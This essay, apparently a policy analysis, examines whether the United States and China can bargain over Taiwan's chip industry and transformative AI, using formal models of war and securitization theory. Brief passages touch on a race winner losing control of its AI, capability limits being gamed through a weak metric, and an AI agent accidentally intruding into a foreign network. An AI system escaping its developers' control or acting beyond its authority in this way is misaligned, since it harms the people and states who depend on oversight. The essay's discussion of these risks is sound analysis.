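The trade deal that the United States and Taiwan signed in January 2026 shows how hard it is to exchange factories for promises. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's summary, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Washington would cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent.

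The deal also linked any future chip tariff to construction. For example, a company building American capacity for 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterward. Chip supply is a divisible good, and the deal treated it as one by exchanging a set amount of market access for a set amount of relocation.

But Taiwan's side of the bargain is harder to undo than the American side, because TSMC cannot ship a finished factory home, while the US government can change a tariff quickly. The US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, and the administration looked for a replacement under Section 301 of the Trade Act, as Taiwan's Public Television Service (2026) explains. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reports one set of new duties in July. In November the US Trade Representative (2026)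 announced findings against 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity. The proposals put Taiwan in the lowest tier, at 15 percent, according to SETN, so Taiwan may end up roughly where the January deal had placed it, though it had to negotiate for that result again.

The general chip tariff was still pending in June 2026. Taiwan's vice premier wanted Washington to settle the quotas and exemptions before introducing it, and said that until then, "the later the better" (Central News Agency, 2026). Taiwanese companies also have some protection because they will spend the money over many years. Wei told investors that the Arizona schedule would depend on the market, so TSMC could slow down if the terms got worse.

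### Could chips buy patience?

Chip supply is divisible, so it could in principle serve as a side-payment in the dispute over sovereignty. In the example of the disputed city, A paid B in instalments that would stop if B attacked. Regular chip sales to China have the same structure. The Party has accepted delay before, so chip sales might persuade it to keep waiting even if they could not persuade it to renounce its claim to Taiwan.

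One obstacle is that chips strengthen the buyer. American officials restricted them because they feared what China's armed forces could do with advanced computing. A concession that makes the recipient more powerful creates a commitment problem like Finland's. Selling China chips that are a generation old is a compromise that lets the United States keep an advantage while giving China something to lose. But China has little reason to count on sales that Washington has stopped and restarted within a few months. So far, the two governments have not traded chip sales for restraint towards Taiwan. When Trump announced the H200 sales, he asked for a share of the revenue instead.

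A deal would become harder if leaders came to believe that whoever governs Taiwan will control the supply of AI chips. Companies could otherwise divide the chips among themselves, but under that belief the chips would be as hard to share as the island. Building factories in several countries would make chip supply less dependent on who governs Taiwan, because no single government could then decide who gets advanced chips. Relocation may therefore make a settlement between Washington and Beijing easier to reach, while leaving Taiwan with less influence over its terms.

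### Has Beijing responded to chips?

China does not seem to want Taiwan because of its chip industry. The Party's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the industry, and none of the Anti-Secession Law's conditions for using force concerns chips. In the Carter Center survey, Chinese respondents gave historical reasons for valuing Taiwan far more often than they mentioned its chip industry.

The timing of China's military pressure on Taiwan also follows political events more closely than industrial ones. China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taipei, and in May 2024, days after President Lai took office. It responded to American chip controls mainly with economic measures, such as restrictions on gallium and germanium. This is weak evidence about why China might invade, because it would lose far more in a war than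 in an exercise that punishes a visit, and because governments choose which reasons to announce.

Beijing also opposed the January 2026 trade deal between Washington and Taipei. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) interprets this as concern that an alliance built around semiconductors would limit China's leverage. But Beijing would probably have objected to any such deal, so its opposition is weak evidence that chips were the concern.

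Decades without an attack don't settle the matter either, because China had other reasons to wait. Beijing's methods would be a better test. A government that wanted the factories in working order would have reason to prefer political pressure or a blockade to bombardment, and to recruit Taiwanese engineers and stockpile foreign equipment beforehand. China has recruited engineers and bought chipmaking machines in large numbers, but it would do both even if it only wanted to build its own industry.

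## Can control over the first transformative AI be shared?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments may find it harder to divide the power it would give them than to divide the chips needed to build it. If the first state to build it gained a lead that no rival could reverse, control over it would be indivisible, like a throne that only one claimant can occupy. If the lead were smaller or shorter, states could bargain over AI much as they bargain over trade and weapons.

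### The case for a prize that nobody can share

AI systems already help engineers build the next generation of AI. If each generation speeds up this work enough, a small lead could quickly grow into a very large one, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, survey what a state might do with such a lead. It might end a rival's ability to retaliate by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, in which a state can get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. Such a state could also break any agreement it had signed before gaining that advantage.

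Some American officials already describe AI as a contest with one winner. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to run such a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model of a race in which the state that comes second gets almost nothing. Its main result is that a worse disaster makes a state less willing to launch a nuclear first strike but no less willing to race for AI. Suppose a first strike uses up 10 units of value to prepare and has a 50 percent chance of disarming the enemy, and a failed strike brings a disaster that destroys 1,000 units. A state that holds back survives, so it should strike only if victory is worth more than (10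 + 0.5 × 1,000) / 0.5 = 1,020. If the disaster were ten times as bad, victory would have to be worth more than 10,020. In the AI race, a state gains no safety by waiting, because its rival will run the same risk of catastrophe anyway. The risk counts equally against racing and waiting, so it doesn't affect the choice. With the same numbers, a state would race if victory were worth more than 10 / 0.5 = 20.

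This explains why one state might gain nothing by holding back alone, but two states could still gain by holding back together, because that would lower the risk. The model also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which is the point in dispute.

Fearon disputes that the first transformative AI would give a state a decisive advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it makes a lasting difference. Patell and Guest also consider it unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible, since the leading state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept; a missile defence that stopped 95 of 100 nuclear warheads would still let five through.

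So far, leads in AI have been short. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* notes that at least three companies take turns having the best model, and that developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have kept catching up. In December 2026 the best of these open models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American models by some months. The true gap may be wider, because the leading laboratories have better models that they have not released.

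A lead of a few months matters more when AI progress is fast. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.4, but if it doubles every two months, the same lead amounts to a factor of 8. China could therefore stay six months behind while the gap in ability grows much larger.

### Which parts of control can states divide?

Unlike a throne, an AI system gives its owner several things to share. A company can sell access to a model without handing over the model, and can limit that access by customer or task. Governments can split the revenue in any proportion and share computing power. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at a November summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of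 computing.

Inspection rights are another part of control. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* describes tools that would let rivals check each other for specific threats without revealing everything else. Decision rights may matter most. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, although the company did not yet know how to design such a process. Two governments could more simply agree that neither will train a more powerful system or put one to military use without the other's consent.

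Such a veto helps show that dominance is the indivisible part of AI, since two states cannot each dominate the other. They can still agree that neither will. Even if they couldn't, Powell showed that both sides would prefer some deals to war, such as a lottery for the indivisible stake.

Some of these shares are much safer to hold than others. The government of the country where a model runs can, within a day, cut off foreign users or stop paying out revenue. Taking back computers located in another state would be much harder. But those computers also make their new owner stronger, so a leading state has most reason to withhold the shares that a rival can rely on.

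### Would abundance make sharing cheap?

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that fighting over resources would make little sense if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many. A later article with the same title explains that each doubling of a person's wealth tends to matter about as much as the last, whether it adds a thousand dollars or a million. Once total wealth has grown enormously, increasing one's share from half to 90 percent adds less than one more doubling.

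Suppose two states start with equal shares and one considers grabbing 90 percent of the total. If the attempt fails, that state gets none of the growth and is left with its starting wealth. The table gives each outcome in doublings of that starting wealth.

| Growth in total resources | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90% | Highest risk of failure worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.58 doublings | 1.43 doublings | 59% |
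| 1,000 times | 9.97 doublings | 10.81 doublings | 8% |

With modest growth, a state might try for the larger share even at worse than even odds, but with thousandfold growth it should settle for half if trying for more has even a 10 percent chance of failing. It should be even more cautious if failure meant a war that also destroyed some of what it had at the start.

The argument depends on leaders seeing the whole expansion at once and making a single choice about it. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that a series of small decisions is different. If growth arrives in steps of 50 percent, leaders face the odds in the first row of the table, and the same temptation to grab, at each step.

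Even if every country became a thousand times richer, there would still be only one most powerful state and only one Taiwan. Drexler accepts that the wish for power over others "remains problematic". He also holds that a poorer state could defend itself against a much richer one if both had advanced technology, but he leaves the argument for this to later work. A government that doubts this claim would have reason to worry about its share of power even if it was content with its share of wealth.

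### How large a shift in power leads to war?

Even if both states would be satisfied with half, each must believe it will keep its half after the other becomes stronger. Powell worked out how large a shift in power must be before a patient state prefers war to accepting that shift.

State A is about to grow stronger, and state B must decide whether to fight now. Let p be A's chance of winning today, Δ the amount by which that chance will rise, and d the share of the stake that war destroys. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) in every later year. If B waits, A will be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, and B can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). A could give B everything until the shift happens, but a very patient state cares little about one good year. B therefore prefers war when

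Δ × (1 − d) > d.

B fights if the shift in the chance of victory, times the share of value that survives war, exceeds the share that war destroys. Because p cancels out, it does not matter who is stronger at the start.

If war destroys 20 percent of the stake, B fights now only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose A's chance is 40 percent now. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to B. If A's chance will rise to 60 percent, B can keep 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52 by waiting, so it waits. If A's chance will rise to 70 percent, B can keep only 0.44 by waiting, so it fights.

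| Share of the stake that war destroys | Shift in the chance of victory needed for war |
|---|---|
| 2% | just over 2 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% or more | no shift is large enough |

Whether power shifts gradually or suddenly also matters. Fearon showed that two states can bargain peacefully over a source of power, such as territory, as long as each concession changes their odds of winning a war only slightly. One side keeps asking for a little more, but never so much that the other would do better by fighting. Powell found that war becomes certain if one concession causes a large enough jump in those odds, and in his version the jump must be at least as large as the shift in the table. Letting China buy slightly better chips looks like one of Fearon's small concessions, while a breakthrough that starts an intelligence explosion looks like Powell's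 jump.

An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being attacked first lowers it by f, no division of the stake deters both sides when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, this happens once f exceeds 12.5 percentage points. AI could create such an advantage if an opening cyberattack could disable the other side's data centres or military command.

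### What AI could do to these quantities

In a real dispute, Δ is the shift a rival expects, so doubts about AI make war less likely. Patell and Guest note that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten other states' survival. Suppose such an advantage would raise America's chance of winning a war from 40 to 100 percent, a shift of 60 points. A rival that thinks there is a 40 percent chance of this expects a shift of 24 points, just below the threshold of 25. If a new result raises its estimate to 50 percent, the expected shift is 30 points and the rival prefers war.

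A slower shift leaves more time to compensate the declining state. In the example where A's chance rises to 70 percent, suppose B's leaders care equally about each of the next 50 years. War is worth 50 × 0.48 = 24 to them. If the shift takes one year and A gives B the whole stake until then, waiting is worth 1 + 49 × 0.44 = 22.6, so B fights. If the shift takes five years, waiting is worth 5 + 45 × 0.44 = 24.8, so B keeps the peace. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it could be over before anyone had time to compensate the declining state.

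China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of anything they might fight over. According to the table, no shift in power should then lead to war. But this result assumes that a later war would be just as destructive, so the stronger state would still have to offer something to avoid it.

Suppose the odds are even and a war today would destroy 60 percent of the stake, so that fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B. If AI will make A certain to win but war stays just as destructive, A would get only 0.4 by fighting, so B can keep 0.6 and prefers to wait. If AI will also let A win without suffering any damage, A can demand everything, and B would rather fight a nuclear war today. An AI that could neutralise a nuclear arsenal would therefore be far more dangerous to peace than one that only improved the odds. This assumes B's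 leaders see some value in winning a ruined world; if they considered nuclear war worse than submission, they would wait.

Abundance could also make war more likely in this model. If the stake is worth 100, a war that destroys 20 destroys a fifth of it. If AI will raise the total to 1,000 whether or not the states fight, the same damage is only 2 percent, and a shift of just over 2 points is enough for war. The share destroyed would be far larger if the war wrecked the chip factories and data centres that the growth depends on, so Drexler's argument is strongest when states must stay at peace to become rich.

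Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack to prevent a rival's breakthrough. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's program. It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

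Private information adds to the danger. States can count missiles, but they have no agreed way to measure how much an AI system adds to military power, so both sides could expect to win. Rendall and colleagues also stress that the winner of a race might lose control of its own AI. That risk gives both governments a reason to slow down, but neither can safely do so without knowing that the other is slowing down too.

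### Promises to share and to show restraint

Benefit-sharing works only if the state that becomes strongest keeps paying after it no longer needs to. In the example of the disputed city, instalments kept the peace because either side could still punish the other for breaking the deal. If one side gains a decisive advantage, the other can no longer punish it, so its promise to share future revenue is worth little.

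Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could still make a believable promise not to threaten other states' survival. Spending money in advance would prove little, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason than a peaceful one to pay whatever kept them from attacking first. Public promises are also weak assurances, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

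The state could also place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But if domination were worth $10 trillion to an aggressive government, the deposit would have to be worth more than that, and its holder would have to be someone the government could not overrule. Even if the promise were sincere, a rival would have to consider that the next leader might break it, and that anyone might change after gaining so much power.

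Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents developers use to define how a model should behave. Developers can't yet make models follow such rules reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to ignore them. Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might reassure a rival that is already unsure whether it faces a threat. In Powell's terms, an imperfect promise would be enough if it brought the expected shift below the threshold.

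### Building it together

In a joint project, the rivals would build the most advanced AI in one place and run it together. This addresses the commitment problem more directly than a promise to share, because neither side would have to wait for the other to keep its word. If both governments learn of each advance at the same time, the project itself doesn't change the balance of power between them.

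Either partner could still cheat by running a secret program with what its scientists had learned, or by copying the weights and leaving. The government hosting the computers could also seize them. The partners could reduce the risk of seizure by splitting the hardware between two countries so that neither half was enough alone, but this would make the system slower and more expensive. A joint project would need much the same inspections as a limit on AI, because each partner would have to know that the other had no large data centre elsewhere.

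Scientists would also have to share knowledge that both governments now guard. The United States restricts which chips China may buy, so it would have to reverse much of its current policy to build the most powerful AI with China.

### Limits that others can check

A limit on how capable AI systems may become would reduce the shift in power itself. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that voluntary pauses will not work if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This is the commitment problem, since a state that pauses alone only helps its rivals.

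On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not say what should happen to a state that broke the rules, and he leaves office at the end of December.

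A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on these limits.

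States that agree to limit AI models need a common way to measure them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's suggestion of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a state could formally comply with the limit while its real power grew.

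The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That seems too harsh, because a requirement to prove safeguards could delay a dangerous system. But an agreement among laboratories would not bind the American and Chinese governments. Governments would have a strong reason to ask for exceptions because, according to the statement, countries have a growing security stake in building the most capable systems.

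According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to verify both that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. The second task might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Some researchers propose chips that enforce limits themselves, but these could take several years to develop. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could monitor agreements impartially, if both sides trusted it.

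Imperfect inspections can be enough if they detect cheating in time for the other side to respond. If a secret program would need a year to shift the odds in a war by 25 percentage points, and inspectors would normally find it within six months, the other side would still have time. If the program would need only three months, it could succeed before inspectors found it, and the agreement would protect neither side. A limit set well below the point at which AI progress might speed up sharply would be easier to enforce, but governments would have to agree to it before they could be sure where that point was.

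### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Each state would therefore have reason not to try. The arrangement does not depend on promises and needs neither a court nor an escrow account, because the rivals would enforce it themselves.

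Sabotage is tempting in Powell's model because it destroys so little. If it could settle the dispute while destroying 2 percent of the stake, a state would choose it over accepting a shift in power of a few percentage points. But the model assumes that war settles the dispute for good, whereas a state that loses a data centre can build another and hide it better. Rendall and colleagues point to disagreement over whether cyberattacks would work at all. A physical strike on American or Chinese soil could start the war that the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent.

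The threat would also have to last for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system. Powell quotes President Eisenhower, who wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. States that spent decades preparing to sabotage each other's AI could reach the same conclusion and look for a way to end the contest.

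Deterrence by sabotage might work better alongside an agreed limit. Without one, each government has to guess which of its projects a rival would consider a bid for dominance, and an ordinary data centre could provoke an attack. A limit would make this clearer, and inspectors could confirm that a state had stayed below it. But inspectors would also learn where a rival keeps its most important computers, the information a saboteur most needs.

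## Does treating AI as a security threat put it beyond negotiation?

Some scholars worry that governments become less willing to negotiate limits on AI once they describe it as a matter of national survival. Political scientists call it securitization when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures. If governments treat a security claim like a sacred value, they could reject a deal that would leave both sides safer.

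### Security claims and sacred values

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025), a person with authority, such as a minister, first declares that the state, the economy, a nation's identity or something else valued faces a threat to its existence. An audience, which may be other officials rather than the public, then has to accept the claim. Acceptance allows measures that would normally be out of bounds, such as suspending civil rights or going to war. If the audience is unconvinced, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue.

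The theory applies whether or not the danger is real. Road accidents kill more people each year than terrorism, but only terrorism has led governments to suspend rights and start wars. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares calling something a security problem to making a promise, because saying the words is the act. A government that says them claims a special right to use whatever means it needs. Wæver warned that leaders can easily abuse this right, and he generally wanted fewer issues treated as security problems and more handled through ordinary politics.

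A security claim, like a sacred value, makes some trades look improper. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that a government may weigh one good against another in ordinary politics, while the language of threat justifies doing whatever survival requires. A minister who has called AI a matter of survival can't easily give up an advantage for lower tariffs, but can accept a deal that makes the country safer, since safety was the reason for the claim. Someone who held AI leadership sacred might refuse even that deal, much as absolutists in the 2007 experiments objected to a promise of peace.

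Suppose a government compares a race with a mutual limit on AI and sees these chances of disaster. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Disaster | Both sides race | Both accept a limit |
|---|---|---|
| The rival gains a decisive advantage | 3% | 5% |
| Someone loses control of an AI system | 10% | 2% |
| Either of these | 13% | 7% |

The limit makes the first disaster slightly more likely because the rival might cheat. So a government that fears only its rival prefers the race, while one that fears both disasters prefers the limit. Both governments treat AI as a matter of survival and disagree only about what threatens them. A government that held its lead sacred would reject any limit that ended the lead, whichever disaster it feared.

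### American words and American measures

American officials often describe leadership in AI as a security need. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced on Ernest Chiang's personal website, calls it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. The Biden administration was less blunt in public, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who heard privately from its senior officials that keeping China from winning mattered more than anything else.

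Different parts of the American government have described AI differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages in 25 statements by American agencies, experts and news organisations. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.7 percent of the labels concerned militarization and 3.3 percent regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 1.6 percent concerned militarization and 20.3 percent regulation. This contrast may come more from the different jobs of the commission and the White House than from any disagreement about AI, since a commission on national security was likely to write about rivals and weapons.

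The measures of 2026 were mostly milder than the talk of dominance suggested. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency will administer. But participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. The Miami Herald reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea.

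Concern about national power also worked against oversight. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier ceremony because he thought a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology. The resulting framework's most unusual feature is its secrecy, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

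Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department went much further. It told the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use them, Reuters (2026) reported.

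This order fits the theory best, because an official named a foreign threat and then took an exceptional step. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how Lutnick stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. Other agencies did not review the order beforehand, and an official told Congress that no review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

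The audience is harder to identify. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, so the public had little chance to accept or reject the case for it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells allow for this by holding that officials can also securitize an issue simply by treating it as a threat.

The government negotiated and lifted the order within three weeks. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to impose the licence again if circumstances changed. The government thus bargained despite its fear of foreign spies, but it can bargain far more easily with a company it regulates than with a rival state.

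The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is hardly exceptional. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies volunteered for internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding. Even if they were binding, audits and board oversight would be familiar tools from banking.

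The chip export controls are a more lasting exceptional measure than any of these. The government has also brought AI into the armed forces, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their systems on classified military networks (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)).

### China and the European Union

Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words appear close together more often than they would by chance.

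| | Word most closely tied to "safety" | What the texts connect most to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | Product assessments and the bodies that certify them |
| United States | Robustness | Separate fields such as education, employment and finance |
| China | Stability | AI-generated content and how providers label it |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The European Union certifies products, the United States tries to make systems reliable, and China protects social order. They argue that this difference, more than rivalry, makes coordination fail.

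The American result is weak because the link between safety and "robustness" appears to be based on a single use of "robustness". Guo and Zhang counted words in overlapping windows of 15 words, so a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows, and "robustness" falls into exactly 15 in the American texts. "Stability" falls into 135 windows in the Chinese texts, or about nine uses. The link between safety and health in the European texts is based on far more uses.

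The two governments' different concerns may not prevent a deal either. If Beijing cares most about what chatbots tell Chinese citizens and Washington cares most about foreign military use, each could give way on what matters less to it. They might not have to agree on what the text of a deal means, just as the governments that voted for Resolution 242 did not have to agree on its meaning.

China's closest equivalent to the American framework for early access is the state's system of testing, risk grading and registration for AI services. This is routine regulation there, so it is harder to call exceptional than the American framework. Wæver's account of Eastern Europe during the Cold War may fit China better than the standard theory does. Eastern Europe's communist governments feared threats from their own societies and treated almost any contact with the West as potentially dangerous, so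 for them security covered much of ordinary life.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told leading figures in AI to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. This is the Chinese measure most like the order to Anthropic, since both governments were trying to keep knowledge of advanced AI from reaching the other.

Chinese officials have been less inclined to describe AI as a race for dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that this story about China "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that the story could still come true if it leads China to believe it has to race. Xiao (2026), a Chinese scholar of security, similarly writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that American officials treat technological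 competition less as a matter of innovation and more as one of national security.

Judging by its measures, the European Union has securitized AI least. Its AI Act, which Guo and Zhang describe as part of a global move to treat AI as a security matter, mostly requires companies to classify, test and document their systems before selling them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count such rules as normal politics and point out that comparable duties are standard for medicines and aircraft.

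### Do rivals bargain over threats to survival?

The history of arms control shows that states can negotiate over security threats. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles from 1972 on because each regarded the other's as a danger to its national survival. Lowering the chance of annihilation can justify concessions that would make no sense in a trade negotiation.

Rivals can also negotiate over what counts as a threat. Wæver describes the easing of tension in Europe during the 1970s and 1980s as "negotiated desecuritization". The West German leader Willy Brandt spoke of "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". By making communist governments feel less threatened, the West took away some of their excuses for repression. The two sides could then use talks about human rights to establish which contacts those governments should tolerate.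 Washington and Beijing could try something similar with AI by agreeing that attacks on data centres are a security matter and that joint medical research is not.

Biological weapons show how a national security motive can lead to a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recount that the United States ended its own program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. They think AI could follow the same path. A government that fears terrorists might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect its rivals too. But the convention did not solve the commitment problem, since it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing.

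Early attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control failed completely. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that builds on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, attributes this partly to disagreement about how dangerous the bomb was. On this account, leaders greatly feared each other but did not fear their shared danger enough. President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapons.

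Sears concluded more generally that great powers may be able to agree when governments see the survival of humanity as at stake, but that rivalry usually prevails when each thinks of its own nation. This matches the hypothetical government above, which preferred the race only while it ignored the danger of losing control. Buzan and Wæver have suggested that governments tend to put the nation first because, unlike humanity, it has a clearly defined opponent.

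Critics in the United States worry most about the domestic effects of security language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such language turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into all-or-nothing questions of national survival, and that AI companies have adopted it to resist regulation. Henripin describes leaders making a territory indivisible in much the same way. A president who has told voters that the country's survival depends on unchallenged dominance will find it harder to explain a treaty that accepts parity.

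Security powers also affect foreign bargaining by letting a president make or break a deal quickly, without waiting for Congress. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic lifted a restriction but reserved the right to restore it, and a foreign government offered such terms would have good reason to doubt their value. Secrecy adds to the problem because inspectors need to see what security officials want to hide.

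Other objections to arms control for AI have little to do with language. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) call traditional arms control ill-suited to AI that matches humans across most tasks, and propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. Separating them would be difficult even if officials stopped calling AI a security threat, because the same AI model can plan a cyberattack or help a pharmacist, whereas missiles have one purpose.

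### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have continued to talk about AI while describing each other as a threat. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Washington summit on 25 September 2026 and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue will cover the technology's risks and benefits, according to Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

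At the Trump-Xi summit, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports only an agreement to discuss such a channel. Either way, no channel was operating when the summit ended.

A communication channel could still help. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing would have to guess whether it was under attack, and a prompt explanation might prevent retaliation. The explanation would reduce the danger from private information only to the extent that Beijing believed it.

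Neither side accepted any limit on what it builds. Mills quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged, while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". According to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Guo and Zhang would probably say that the two sides mean different things by the shared term.

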